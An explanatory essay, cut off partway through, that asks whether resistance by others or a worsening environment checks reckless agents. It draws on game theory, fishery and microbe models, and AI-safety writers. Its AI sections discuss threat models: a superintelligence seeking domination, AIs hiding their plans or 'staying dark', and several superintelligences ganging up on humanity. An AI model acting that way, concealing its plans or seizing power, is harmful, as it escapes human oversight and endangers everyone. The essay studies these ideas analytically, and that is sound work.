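# Whether reckless strategies become unstable when many agents depend on a shared environment

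## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

According to a recurring argument, reckless behaviour is self-defeating in a world with many powerful agents. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a company, a state or an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Agents often depend on a shared environment, such as a fishery, a computer network, a legal order or the climate, which one agent can damage for all. A reckless strategy benefits the agent that uses it but puts that environment at serious risk. The reasoning is that the other agents, who also depend on the environment, will stop the reckless agent, punish it or shut it out, and that an agent clever enough to foresee this will not try.

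Writers on AI have made versions of this argument since at least 2007. They apply it to a multipolar world, one with several powerful agents, none stronger than all the others combined. If the argument is sound, people might be fairly safe in such a world even among AI systems that do not share their values, because the systems would restrain one another.

Restraint and resistance can both protect the environment. An agent shows restraint when it chooses not to use a reckless strategy. Other agents show resistance when they accept some loss to themselves to stop, punish or exclude an agent that does use one. According to the argument, agents restrain themselves because they expect others to resist if they don't.

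### Two meanings of "unstable"

People who call reckless strategies unstable usually mean that these strategies do not last. A strategy is strategically unstable if its users would do better by abandoning it, or if it becomes less common over time as other strategies spread. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard test for each condition.

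For agents who calculate, the test of stability comes from the mathematician John Nash. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent would gain by changing only its own strategy. If every agent is reckless and any one of them would do better by stopping, the group is not in equilibrium.

The other test requires successful strategies to spread but doesn't require any calculation. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. John Maynard Smith introduced the idea in 1972, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*, and it became widely known after he and George Price published "The Logic of Animal Conflict" a year later. Let E(A, B) be what an agent earns by playing A against an opponent who plays B. Strategy S is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than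 E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). A newcomer playing T therefore either earns less against residents than residents do, or earns the same against residents but less than residents do against newcomers.

A strategy's stability doesn't determine whether the environment survives. Behaviour that passes both tests can still cause collapse, the breakdown of the environment itself. A crew that overfishes may earn more than its careful neighbours in every season until the stock disappears. An unstable strategy can also cause collapse, since an agent might wreck a network in a single attempt, and the survivors might then destroy it, so that nobody ever copies what it did. The argument can therefore show that the environment is safe only if the reckless strategy fails before it does its damage.

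### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Other agents depend on the environment that the reckless strategy endangers.
2. They notice the threat in time to act.
3. At least some of them gain by resisting, even after paying what resistance costs.
4. Those who resist are together strong enough to succeed.
5. The reckless agent foresees this and holds back, or else the others remove it.

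The conclusion depends on all of them. Suppose an agent could seize control of a computer network on which others run their business. If the others have their own networks to fall back on, they lose nothing and have nothing to defend. If the seizure takes an hour and they need a day to understand it, they find out too late. They may see it coming and still not act, because each would lose more by fighting than by letting it happen. They may also fight and lose. And an agent that misjudges its chances, or doesn't care about them, may make an attempt that is bound to fail, and the others then have to remove it before it does lasting harm.

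Moderate doubts about each premise can leave the whole argument in serious doubt. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all of them together about a one-in-three chance. That would not make recklessness likely to win, because agents may hold back for other reasons, such as avoiding damage to themselves or having no wish to do harm. But then something other than resistance is protecting the environment, and the argument does not explain why it is safe.

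### A worked example

Suppose a reckless act gains 15 units for the agent who commits it and does 100 units of damage, shared equally by all the agents, including that one. Any other agent can stop the act by giving up 5 units, and all the agents know these figures. The outcome depends on how many agents there are.

| Number of agents | Loss to each | Author's net result | Net result for one victim who stops the act alone, compared with letting it happen | Loss to all the others together |
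|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | −5 | +15 | 80 |
| 10 | 10 | +5 | +5 | 90 |
| 20 | 5 | +10 | 0 | 95 |
| 100 | 1 | +14 | −4 | 99 |

With 5 agents, the agent who commits the act loses more than it gains, so nobody needs to resist. With 10, that agent gains 15 and loses 10, but any one of the nine victims would benefit from giving up 5 to avoid losing 10. The argument is most convincing in this case. With 100, the agent gains 15 and loses 1, and no single victim would benefit from giving up 5 to avoid losing 1, although together they lose 99. The act benefits the agent who commits it once there are at least 7 agents, and with 20 or more, no victim benefits from stopping it alone.

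Adding agents therefore strengthens one premise and weakens another. A larger group has more to lose in total and is probably stronger if it acts together, but each member has less reason of its own to act.

The ninety-nine victims could still share the work. If six of them split it equally, each would give up about 0.83 to avoid losing 1, and if all ninety-nine did, each would give up about 0.05. The obstacle is free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. In *The Free Rider Problem*, his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cullity (2025) describes the puzzle for political scientists as why groups ever manage to supply such benefits steadily when the incentives favour free riding.

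Stopping a reckless agent benefits everyone, so resistance invites free riding too. Second-order free riding means leaving others to punish or stop those who do harm. Each of the six contributors would rather be among the ninety-three who save 1 and contribute nothing. Even in the group of 10, a victim who stops the act ends up 5 better off than if it had gone ahead, but one who waits for somebody else to stop it ends up 10 better off.

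If the others only block the act, and a blocked attempt does the author no harm, the author will try whenever there is any chance of success. To deter the author, the others need to impose a penalty, which leaves them somewhat worse off too. Suppose the penalty is 20 and p is the chance that they stop the act and impose it. In the group of 10, the author's expected gain is 5(1 − p) − 20p, which is negative when p exceeds 0.2. In the group of 100, the author stands to gain 14 instead of 5, so the same penalty deters only if p exceeds about 0.41.

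The figures also show the difference between an unstable strategy and an unstable environment. Suppose that all 100 agents have such an act available, that the damage adds up, and that nobody resists. If they all go ahead, each gains 15 but suffers 100 in damage, a net loss of 85. An agent that alone held back would give up the gain of 15 and reduce its own damage by only 1. Universal recklessness is therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though it ruins every agent.

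### Cooperation as a means to almost any goal

The AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall gave an early and unusually full version of the argument in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*. He drew on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs met repeatedly and chose each time whether to cooperate or cheat. The program tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, prospered by cooperating with other "nice" programs. Hall concluded that where agents can recognise one another, cooperators do well and can eventually form an evolutionarily stable strategy. He expected superintelligent machines to understand this at least as well as people do.

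Much of Hall's argument is that cheats would fare badly among such machines. The machines could track one another's conduct in far more detail than humans can, and for many more individuals, so honest ones could find each other and exclude the rest. A cheat could not rely on dying before it was caught, because the machines would have no natural lifespan. As Hall put it, "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". He also counted self-interest as a stabilising trait in the right setting, because a community has no hold over a creature that wants nothing for itself.

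He also saw that somebody has to bear the burden of enforcement. A person who has been wronged is often better off forgetting it than mounting a long and dangerous pursuit. In Hall's account, humans evolved a thirst for revenge that overcomes this problem, because wrongdoers are deterred when they know their victims will chase them whatever the risk. He thought a police force was a much better arrangement. In the worked example, a police force is a way for the ninety-nine to contribute their 0.05 in advance.

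His other main reason is trade. Suppose a worker can make eight widgets or four gadgets an hour, while a neighbour can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day the worker makes 64 widgets and the neighbour makes 8 gadgets, and they swap 12 widgets for the 8 gadgets. The worker now has 52 widgets and 8 gadgets, which would have taken eight and a half hours to make alone. The neighbour has 12 widgets, which would have taken twelve hours to make alone. Hall inferred that AIs would still gain by trading with people even after becoming much more productive than people.

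Hall wrote the book's preface as a letter to future AIs and later quoted it in the Foresight Institute's *Evolving altruism*. He urged the AIs to keep whatever consciences their makers had given them, reasoning that it is better to live with a conscience among others who have one than to be a psychopath in a society of psychopaths. When he introduced the passage to new readers, he added that AIs would be better than people at designing moral codes that prevent tragedies of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource by each taking too much. Hall compares a society where everyone has a conscience with one where no one does, but an agent that controls only its own conduct could also cheat while everyone else stays honest. He needs the tracking and the police to prevent that.

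Hall's version gives reasons for thinking that agents will notice cheats, will have a way to share the burden of dealing with them, and will foresee all this. He offers less on whether honest agents will be strong enough to deal with cheats. He also warned that AIs could differ in ability far more than humans do, which might cancel the pressure towards reciprocity.

Mark Waser, another AI researcher, reached a similar conclusion a year later. Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, restates the case he made in 2008 against Steve Omohundro. Omohundro had argued that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably pursue resources as human sociopaths do. Waser replied that any intelligence with enough foresight would know that such conduct works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". His argument depends on how strong the villagers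 are and on whether the AI can anticipate them. Omohundro also hoped, on his site Self-Aware Systems (2009), that the losses caused by conflict could provide a foundation for peaceful societies.

The villagers illustrate a more general thesis, that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, a state that a system moves towards once it comes near. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), on his blog The Multiverse According to Ben, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel took this to mean roughly that societies without some norm of cooperation are unlikely to survive, and that new societies tend to develop one as they grow. He thought the thesis plausible for agents of roughly equal capability. He noted that oppressed humans can eventually revolt because their oppressors have more social power but about the same natural abilities.

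Waser answered in the comments that slavery ended because it was less profitable than cooperation, and that revolt had little to do with it. If that is true of oppression in general, the argument no longer requires anyone to be strong enough to resist it. By 2014 he was saying explicitly that many diverse minds have advantages over a single immense one, and that these would eventually favour sociability whether or not anyone could threaten the AI. He conceded that a badly designed system might behave like a sociopath long enough to cause trouble in the meantime.

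Waser and Hall thus give two separate reasons for restraint, the fear of resistance and the usefulness of partners. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises Waser as claiming that cooperation, collaboration and trade are "convergent instrumental goals", meaning steps that help with almost any final aim. In the paper's own model, agents trade only while trade yields more than force. The usefulness of partners gives an agent a reason for restraint towards those it needs, but it does not by itself give anyone a reason to resist on behalf of those the agent doesn't need.

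### A law that robots need for themselves

The economist Robin Hanson relied on law where Hall and Waser had relied on morality. At a 2009 workshop, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, but Hanson thought law mattered more. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that people choosing a country to retire to would ask about prices, company they liked, and whether the place kept theft and violence in check, rather than study surveys of its inhabitants' values. Humans among vastly more capable robots would be in much the same position, with few skills to sell and some property to live on. If the robots kept the peace among themselves by the same law that protected human property, people could do well for a long time.

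In Hanson's version, the shared environment is the legal order, and the reckless strategy is to rob or exterminate a group it protects. He gave his reasons the next day in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, which begins with a passage from a 1994 essay on "uploads", software copies of human minds. Hanson argues that short people could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, partly because they know blond people might be next and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Similarly, nobody tries to get rid of retirees, although everyone else could agree to do it.

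Hanson gave several reasons for this peace. Coordinating would take the predators a lot of effort, so the group they "eat" must be large enough to make it worthwhile. Having done it once, they could do it again more easily, and everyone would have more reason to fear being in the next group. Victims who live and work among the rest would hear of the plan early. They could retaliate against its proposers, suggest other targets or fight, and their loss would disrupt the lives of everyone who dealt with them.

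In the worked example, the difficulty of acting together protects a reckless agent from its victims. Hanson considers a kind of recklessness that itself requires many agents to act together, so the same difficulty protects the victims. His version therefore depends less on the resisters' strength, and he conceded that a large enough majority could always destroy a small group if it agreed to. It relies instead on the robots' need for this law in their own dealings, on early warning, and on the fear of being next. It also applies only if the robots are well integrated into society and gain their power gradually, keeping the law at each step.

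In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson attributed the decline of war and theft over recent centuries mostly to better ways of making commitments and monitoring key acts, and little to empathy. He therefore advised that humans and robots live intermingled, so that natural alliances include members of both groups, and that they use the same or similar institutions to keep the peace within each group and between them.

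### Many AIs against the occasional bad actor

The argument began to matter in practice in December 2015, when Elon Musk and Sam Altman launched OpenAI, the organisation that later made ChatGPT, with pledges of more than a billion dollars. They intended to make its work freely available. The journalist Steven Levy, interviewing them for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over*, asked whether this would also empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman replied with an analogy to people, which Alexander (2015) quotes at length in *Should AI Be Open?*. He said that most humans are good and that their "collective force" contains the bad ones. Similarly, he thought many AIs would probably work to stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than everything else.

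OpenAI's founders had discussed this beforehand at a dinner, according to an account quoted in *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023). They compared having a few systems controlled by big corporations with having many independent ones, and settled on many as a set of checks and balances.

Altman's version is more modest than it may sound, because it does not require reckless agents to foresee anything. He was comparing many AIs with one, and he expected bad actors to appear and the others to contain them. His argument depends on the others being strong enough to do so, which he inferred from their numbers and from the absence of any overwhelmingly powerful system. He inferred their willingness to resist from the goodness of the majority. Good agents may well accept a loss of 5 to spare others a loss of 99, so the arithmetic of the worked example need not stop them. But the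 analogy with humans gives no reason to expect that AIs will be good in the same proportion as humans, or that they will notice a bad actor in time.

### Mutual fear

*A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a 2025 post by the investor Albert Wenger on his blog Continuations, makes the argument without assuming that AIs will be good. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people.) Wenger was arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who favoured a national project to build superintelligence, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Wenger thought the nuclear comparison supported the opposite conclusion. The world avoided nuclear war, he wrote, because the bomb's secrets leaked and a second power acquired it, which made a first strike suicidal. He argued that a superintelligence that tries to dominate should likewise expect others to oppose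 it and perhaps destroy it, and that it is much more likely to recognise this if there are many superintelligences.

The title comes from Liu Cixin's *Three-Body Problem* novels, in which civilisations stay silent for fear that a more advanced one will detect and destroy them. Wenger expected superintelligences to "stay dark" similarly, each gathering enough resources to pursue its own purposes but not enough to attract attention. This would not require the systems to be aligned with human interests or with one another's. He found the idea "somewhat reassuring", but granted that many superintelligences could also gang up on humanity.

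This is the purest case of restraint based on expected resistance, and Wenger's argument needs all five premises. The most distinctive is that rivals would notice a bid for domination, since the restraint depends on what they can see. They can detect a bid that requires a conspicuous pile of resources. Fear of detection does much less to discourage a reckless act that needs few resources, and the others will also struggle to observe the plans of an AI that has learned to stay hidden. Wenger also assumes that a rival would think attacking the usurper worthwhile. This is most plausible when there are few superintelligences and each would lose a great deal if the usurper succeeded, as in the group of 10. In a larger population, each might prefer to stay hidden and leave the attack to another.

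## Does a deteriorating environment stop reckless behaviour by itself?

Agents would not need to resist one another if damage to the shared environment were enough to make each of them hold back. For example, a fishing crew has less reason to buy a bigger net when few fish are left, so overfishing might end before the stock disappears, even if no other crew objects.

Damage to the environment stops reckless behaviour by itself only if, once the environment is bad enough, an individual agent does better by showing restraint than by being reckless. The earlier example of 100 reckless agents doesn't meet this condition. The damage ruins them all, but any agent that stopped alone would still be worse off than if it had continued.

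### A model in which damage changes the incentives

Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, built a model in which damage does have this effect. Its agents are either cooperators, who use a common resource with restraint, or defectors, who overuse it. Two quantities change over time: x, the share of agents who cooperate, and n, the state of the environment, which runs from 0 (depleted) to 1 (healthy). Agents meet in random pairs, and their earnings depend on both their choices and on n. In the main example, these are the payoffs at the two extremes:

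| | Healthy, other cooperates | Healthy, other defects | Depleted, other cooperates | Depleted, other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| A defector earns | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In a healthy environment, a defector earns more whatever the other agent does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, because two defectors earn 1 each while two cooperators would earn 3 each. In a depleted environment, the two rows of the payoff table swap, so a cooperator earns more whatever the other agent does. Between these extremes, each payoff is the average of its healthy and depleted values, weighted by n. On average, a cooperator then earns (1 − 2n)(1 + x) more than a defector, so cooperators earn more than defectors when n is below one half and less when it is above.

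Strategies that earn more become more common, and the agents' behaviour in turn changes the environment:

ε dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 + x)(1 − 2n)

dn/dt = n(1 − n)[θx − (1 − x)]

Here a small ε means that behaviour changes quickly compared with the environment, and θ is the rate at which cooperators repair the environment relative to the rate at which defectors damage it. The environment recovers only when θx is greater than 1 − x, where x is the fraction of agents who cooperate, so x must exceed 1/(1 + θ). If cooperators repair twice as fast as defectors damage, θ is 2 and more than a third of the agents must cooperate for the environment to recover.

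When the environment is nearly depleted and almost everyone defects, cooperators earn more than defectors, so they multiply. Once they pass one third of the population, the environment begins to recover. When its state, n, passes one half, defectors earn more again. They multiply, but the environment keeps improving until cooperators fall below one third. It then declines, and when n drops below one half, cooperators earn more again and the cycle repeats.

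With these payoffs, the cycle never dies down or grows. The equations also imply that, over a complete cycle, the share of cooperators averages exactly 1/(1 + θ) and the state of the environment averages exactly one half, however large the swings. An environment that is nearly destroyed in every cycle therefore has the same average condition as one that hardly changes.

Vaccination is one of the paper's real examples. When a disease is rare, parents see little reason to vaccinate. When too few do, outbreaks return and give parents a reason to vaccinate again. This feedback curbs non-vaccination because unvaccinated children are the most likely to fall ill, but it does so only after an outbreak.

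### Depletion, a steady mixture or growing cycles

Everything above depends on the assumption that the rows in the table are exchanged. Weitz and colleagues then tried every possible ordering of payoffs in a depleted environment, while keeping defection profitable in a healthy one.

| In a depleted environment, cooperating pays better than defecting | What happens in the long run |
|---|---|
| Never | Lasting depletion |
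| Only if the other agent cooperates | Lasting depletion |
| Only if the other agent defects | Lasting depletion or a steady mixture |
| Whatever the other agent does | A steady mixture or cycles |

In the second row, a depleted environment full of cooperators recovers, but its recovery makes defection profitable. Defectors then take over and deplete the environment again, and this time nobody gains by being the first to cooperate.

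In the third row, the outcome depends on whether the depleted environment supports enough cooperators to repair it. In one of the paper's examples, θ is only 0.2, so about 83% of agents must cooperate before the environment improves. The payoffs hold cooperation at 75%, so the environment stays depleted. If a cooperator who meets a defector earns 9 instead of 4, the depleted environment can support 89% cooperation. The environment then recovers, but only to about a fifth of full health.

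In the last row, the result depends on whether agents gain more by leading a change or by following one. The terms come from *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* (Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay, 2020). An agent can lead a "gold rush" by being the first to overuse a healthy resource, or lead an "environmental movement" by being the first to switch to restraint when the resource is poor. It can also follow either change once it is under way. If the product of the two incentives to follow is larger than the product of the two incentives to lead, agents tend to change together and overshoot, and the cycles grow. If the product for leading is larger, some agents change early and the system settles. In one numerical example from Weitz and colleagues, the products are 0.375 for following and 0.125 for leading, and the cycles grow. In another, they are 1.5 and 2.85, and the system settles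 to a steady mixture of strategies with the environment at about 40% of full health. The payoffs in the first table make the products equal, so those cycles keep their size.

When the cycles grow, each one brings the environment closer to complete depletion and keeps it there for longer. In the equations, the environment always recovers because a tiny fraction of cooperators always survives. Real populations consist of whole individuals, so the last cooperators can die out. *Spatial interactions and oscillatory tragedies of the commons* (Lin and Weitz, 2019) simulated 10,000 individuals, and chance eventually carried the cycling populations to a state they could not leave, such as one with no cooperators. A reckless strategy can therefore lose ground in every cycle, once it has done enough damage, and the system can still collapse.

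Both rows that allow an escape from depletion require cooperation in a depleted environment to have a higher payoff than defection, even when everyone else defects. This condition qualifies the lesson Weitz drew in Georgia Tech's *Game Theory Shows How Tragedies of the Commons Might be Averted*, that "idealism matters" because a few cooperators can improve conditions for all. In his model, those few survive and spread only where cooperating gives them a higher payoff than defecting would.

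### What a fishery's own brake can do

A fishery is a more favourable case than these models because fish breed without help. Tilman and colleagues studied resources that regrow by themselves, with agents who harvest at either high or low effort. They found that harvesting settles into a stable mixture of the two kinds of harvester, although they had expected that even simple harvesting might produce cycles of collapse and recovery.

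The reason is that effort costs money. In their model, profit is e(pqη − w), where e is effort, η is the stock, p is the price of fish, q is how efficiently a unit of effort catches them and w is the cost of that unit. When η falls below w/(pq), each unit of effort loses money, so the harvesters who fish hardest lose the most. These losses would discourage the crew with the net even if nobody resisted them.

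But falling profits restrain fishing only very late. High and low effort can coexist only when they are equally profitable, which here means that neither makes any profit. The stock level at which this happens depends on costs and technology, not on what the fish need, and it halves if fishing becomes twice as efficient. Tilman and colleagues capped effort at a level the stock could survive, so their result covers whether the stock cycles but not whether heavier fishing would wipe it out.

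How fast the resource can grow matters at least as much as how people behave. In the model in Chen and Szolnoki (2018), *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game*, each user has an allowance proportional to the remaining stock, and violators take 50% more. Depletion therefore shrinks the gain from overuse but never reverses it, and only inspections and fines can make violators stop. In the paper's examples, a population of rule-followers removes the resource at a rate of 0.5 and a population of violators at 0.75. When the resource's growth rate was 0.3, strict enforcement made everybody obey, but the resource still ran out because the allowance was too large. With a growth rate of 0.6, full obedience kept the stock at a sixth of its maximum, while very weak enforcement let it fall below 1%. With a growth rate of 1, a quarter of the maximum stock would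 remain even if everybody broke the rules.

### Delay and repeated dealings

A deteriorating environment is less effective at curbing reckless behaviour when its feedback arrives late. In the model of Weitz and colleagues, how fast the environment changes relative to behaviour does not affect the eventual outcome, because only agents' actions change the environment. Tilman and colleagues found that this is a special case. If a resource renews itself or a pollutant decays by itself, lasting cycles require an environment that responds slowly compared with behaviour. *Coevolutionary game dynamics with localized environmental resource feedback* (2024) describes a similar change in a spatial prisoner's dilemma, where fast enough renewal turns oscillation into a steady state. In *Eco-evolutionary dynamics with environmental feedback*, Wang and Fu (2020) review a model of group projects in which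 cooperation lasts only if the rewards for it adjust quickly enough.

Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, removed the delay altogether by setting the state of the environment equal to the current share of cooperators. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the population then settles at half cooperators and half defectors from any starting mix of the two, in an environment halfway between ruin and health. Immediate feedback prevents collapse in this model but does not bring full recovery, because a healthier environment would again reward defection.

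Agents in all these models treat each encounter as if it were their last with that partner. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (Mandal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) instead models two agents who meet many times. An agent cooperates with probability p if its partner cooperated last time and with probability q if its partner defected, so tit-for-tat is p = 1 and q = 0. The resource recovers when p + q is greater than 1. Slightly different strategies appear from time to time, and those that earn more take over.

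Researchers have found that starting from some strategies close to tit-for-tat always leads to full recovery, even when the payoffs of a single encounter favour defection in every state of the environment. Starting from other strategies can still end in ruin. The improvement comes from tit-for-tat's mild resistance to cheating, not from the damage itself. An agent that cheats loses its partner's cooperation in the next round.

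Mandal and colleagues then added rewards for cooperators who meet defectors, and fines for defectors who meet cooperators. Complete depletion becomes impossible from every starting strategy only if the reward in a depleted environment exceeds the payoff a cooperator gives up. So cooperating among defectors must again be the better choice, and a fine without a large enough reward cannot guarantee against depletion. Incentives can also cause oscillation. In one example, a cooperator gives up a payoff of 1 and the fine in a depleted environment is 1.6. With a reward above 1.6 the population settles, but with a reward of 1.5 the strategies and the resource rise and fall indefinitely. An outside institution supplies these incentives, so nobody in the model can leave others to fund enforcement.

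### Does foresight help?

The agents discussed so far copy whichever strategies have been doing well and never look ahead. People who hope that powerful AI systems will spare their shared environment are usually thinking of agents that do look ahead, so it matters whether foresight alone would make them spare it.

"The Great Fish War" (1980), by the economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman, models two countries that fish the same waters. Each plans over an unlimited future, knows exactly how the fish reproduce, and correctly predicts the other's catch, so any overfishing does not result from ignorance or haste. In a simple case that can be solved in full, the stock is measured so that it would be 1 if nobody fished, and each year's stock is the square root of what the fishers left the year before. The fishers value next year's catch almost as highly as this year's. The long-run results,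 extended to ten countries, are as follows.

| Number of countries | Share of the stock left each year | Long-run stock | Total yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1/11 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

A sole owner keeps the stock at the level that gives the largest sustainable catch. Two rival countries leave a smaller stock and catch less between them, and ten together catch only a third of what the sole owner would. Each country knows this, but one that leaves a fish in the sea gives up the whole fish, while its rivals will take part of whatever that fish produces. The outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no country gains by changing only its own catch.

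Foresight still reduces overfishing. If the two countries valued next year's catch half as highly as this year's, they would leave a seventh of the stock instead of a third. But however patient they are, rivals leave less than a sole owner would, and the gap widens as more countries join. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2016) also compares uncoordinated with collectively optimal harvesting, for a continuum of consumers in which no single consumer's restraint affects the stock.

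Stocks in the fish war recover so quickly that the countries could never fish a species to extinction. A stock cut to 1% of its natural size recovers to 10% by the next year. But the model also leaves out a possible source of restraint, because Levhari and Mirman let each country's catch depend only on the current stock. Countries that remembered who had overfished could threaten to retaliate, and far-sighted countries would take such threats seriously. Foresight might then produce restraint, but through fear of resistance, as in Wenger's argument about superintelligences.

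### Evolutionary suicide

Damage to the environment does not reliably stop reckless behaviour when strategies evolve over many generations by natural selection, without any calculation. Selection can favour a trait at every step until the population that carries it can no longer survive and goes extinct. Biologists call this "evolutionary suicide".

*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* analyses a mathematical model of microbes in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of nutrients and a steady outflow of fluid. The microbes must keep growing or be washed out. Cooperators use part of their food to make an enzyme that all the microbes need to digest the nutrient, while cheats use all of theirs for growth. Cooperators alone can survive indefinitely, but if any cheats are present at the start, both kinds eventually die out.

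The worsening environment doesn't save the population, because it harms cheats and cooperators equally. As the enzyme becomes scarce, cheats grow more slowly, but cooperators in the same fluid grow more slowly still because they continue to use resources to make the enzyme. The advantage of cheating shrinks towards zero but never becomes a disadvantage, so in this case recklessness remains evolutionarily stable until the population dies out.

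Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen showed in 2001 that, in a broad class of models, a population can evolve a trait that drives it extinct only if the population collapses abruptly when the trait passes some threshold. If numbers dwindled smoothly to zero, the last few individuals would live in an almost empty environment, where a mutant with an even more damaging trait could not multiply and take over. A threshold removes this protection, because the population may still be large and the trait still advantageous just before the collapse. Many populations have such thresholds, for instance where animals must be numerous enough to find mates or defend themselves.

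Experiments with the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* have produced both collapse and survival. When these bacteria starve, they gather in large groups and some turn into hardy spores. Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer (2003) mixed normal bacteria with cheating strains, which form few spores alone but more than their share alongside normal bacteria. They then put the mixtures through repeated rounds of starvation and growth. Some cheating strains persisted at high frequency and did little harm. Others caused a crash that the population survived, or died out while the normal bacteria recovered. In some cases everything died. The cheats that eliminated only themselves fit the hopeful argument that a deteriorating environment stops reckless behaviour, but nothing guaranteed that this outcome would be typical.

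### Why parasites go on harming their hosts

A parasite's shared environment is its host. Biologists long believed that parasites would therefore evolve to be harmless, since a parasite that kills its host destroys its own home. Roy Anderson and Robert May explained in 1982 why this need not happen. In a simple model, the number of new infections that one infected host causes is

R₀ = βN / (μ + α + γ)

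where β is the rate of transmission, N the number of hosts available, α the extra death rate due to the parasite (its virulence), μ the host's ordinary death rate and γ its recovery rate. If virulence had no connection with transmission, lower virulence would always be better for the parasite, because its host would stay infectious for longer. But a parasite that multiplies faster often both does more harm and spreads more readily. Then the strain that spreads best is one with intermediate virulence. For example, if transmission rises with the square root of virulence, R₀ is highest when α equals μ + γ. At that point the parasite kills half the hosts it infects.

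One example is the myxoma virus, which the Australian government released in 1950 to control rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues found that somewhat milder strains had become the most common. Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on a rabbit's skin. The original strain killed rabbits so quickly that mosquitoes had little time to pick it up, while the mildest strains produced less virus in the skin and let rabbits recover. The strains that spread best were in between, and still killed roughly 70 to 95% of rabbits that had no inherited resistance. As wild rabbits evolved greater resistance, the virus evolved too, and some later strains were again extremely deadly to laboratory rabbits without that resistance.

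The virus became milder because of the damage it did. A strain that killed a rabbit too early lost its own chance to spread from that rabbit, but it faced no extra disadvantage for reducing the number of rabbits available to all strains. The virus therefore stopped becoming milder at the level that was best for its spread, which was still very far from the level that would have been best for the rabbits.

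Even this limited restraint is harder to maintain when several strains share one host. A strain that multiplies slowly to keep the host alive leaves more of the host to its faster competitors, much as a country that limits its catch in the fish war leaves more fish to its rival. Restraint depends on whether those who show it also get the benefit.

### Local and wide mixing

Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested this in 2006 with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and T4, a virus that infects and kills it. They spread the bacteria and viruses across a large network of small wells on laboratory plates. At regular intervals, a robot moved a little fluid from each well into fresh medium and carried some between wells. Bacteria colonised empty wells, viruses arrived and killed them, and viruses without bacteria to infect were diluted away. Each well was therefore an environment that could collapse,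 and the viruses survived only by reaching bacteria in other wells.

In one treatment, the experimenters moved fluid only between neighbouring wells, and in another, fluid could come from anywhere in the network. They called the two kinds of virus that evolved "prudent" and "rapacious". Rapacious viruses won when both kinds competed for the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive when they had the bacteria to themselves. Prudent viruses came to dominate when movement was local, while rapacious ones evolved when it was unrestricted.

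When viruses move only locally, rapacious ones bear more of the damage they cause. They run out of bacteria nearby, while the descendants of prudent viruses mostly meet one another. Unrestricted movement lets rapacious viruses leave the wells they have ruined and reach bacteria that prudent viruses have spared. Neither treatment involved policing, so this is good evidence that damage alone can favour restraint, and that the effect depends on the damage staying near those who cause it.

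Local interaction does not always help prevent depletion, however. Lin and Weitz placed their simulated agents on a grid, where each met only its neighbours. This sometimes prevented depletion when cooperating in the depleted environment paid only against other cooperators (the second row of the earlier table), because clusters of cooperators could form and spread. But it made depletion harder to prevent when cooperating paid only against defectors, because cooperators then do better when scattered. When resources spread instantly across the grid, one large cluster of cooperators grew and shrank in wider and wider swings until it disappeared.

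### Policing in insect colonies

In honeybee colonies, the queen lays almost all the eggs and the workers raise the young. Workers cannot mate, but they can still have sons, because unfertilised eggs develop into males. A worker that lays eggs gains descendants while the others do the work, and the colony would suffer if many workers did this. Honeybee workers live with close relatives and depend completely on the colony, and hardly any of them try to lay eggs.

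Kinship explains part of this. A worker shares half her genes with her own son and a quarter with a son of the queen, so she would do better to lay her own eggs. If the queen has mated equally with k males, a worker shares on average 1/8 + 1/(4k) with another worker's son. With one mate this is 0.375, more than the 0.25 she shares with the queen's sons. Honeybee queens mate with ten or more males, which lowers it to 0.15 or less. Each honeybee worker would therefore gain both from laying eggs and from stopping other workers from doing so. Honeybee workers do eat nearly all the eggs that other workers lay. Eating an egg takes little effort and has an immediate benefit, so these workers have little reason to leave it to others.

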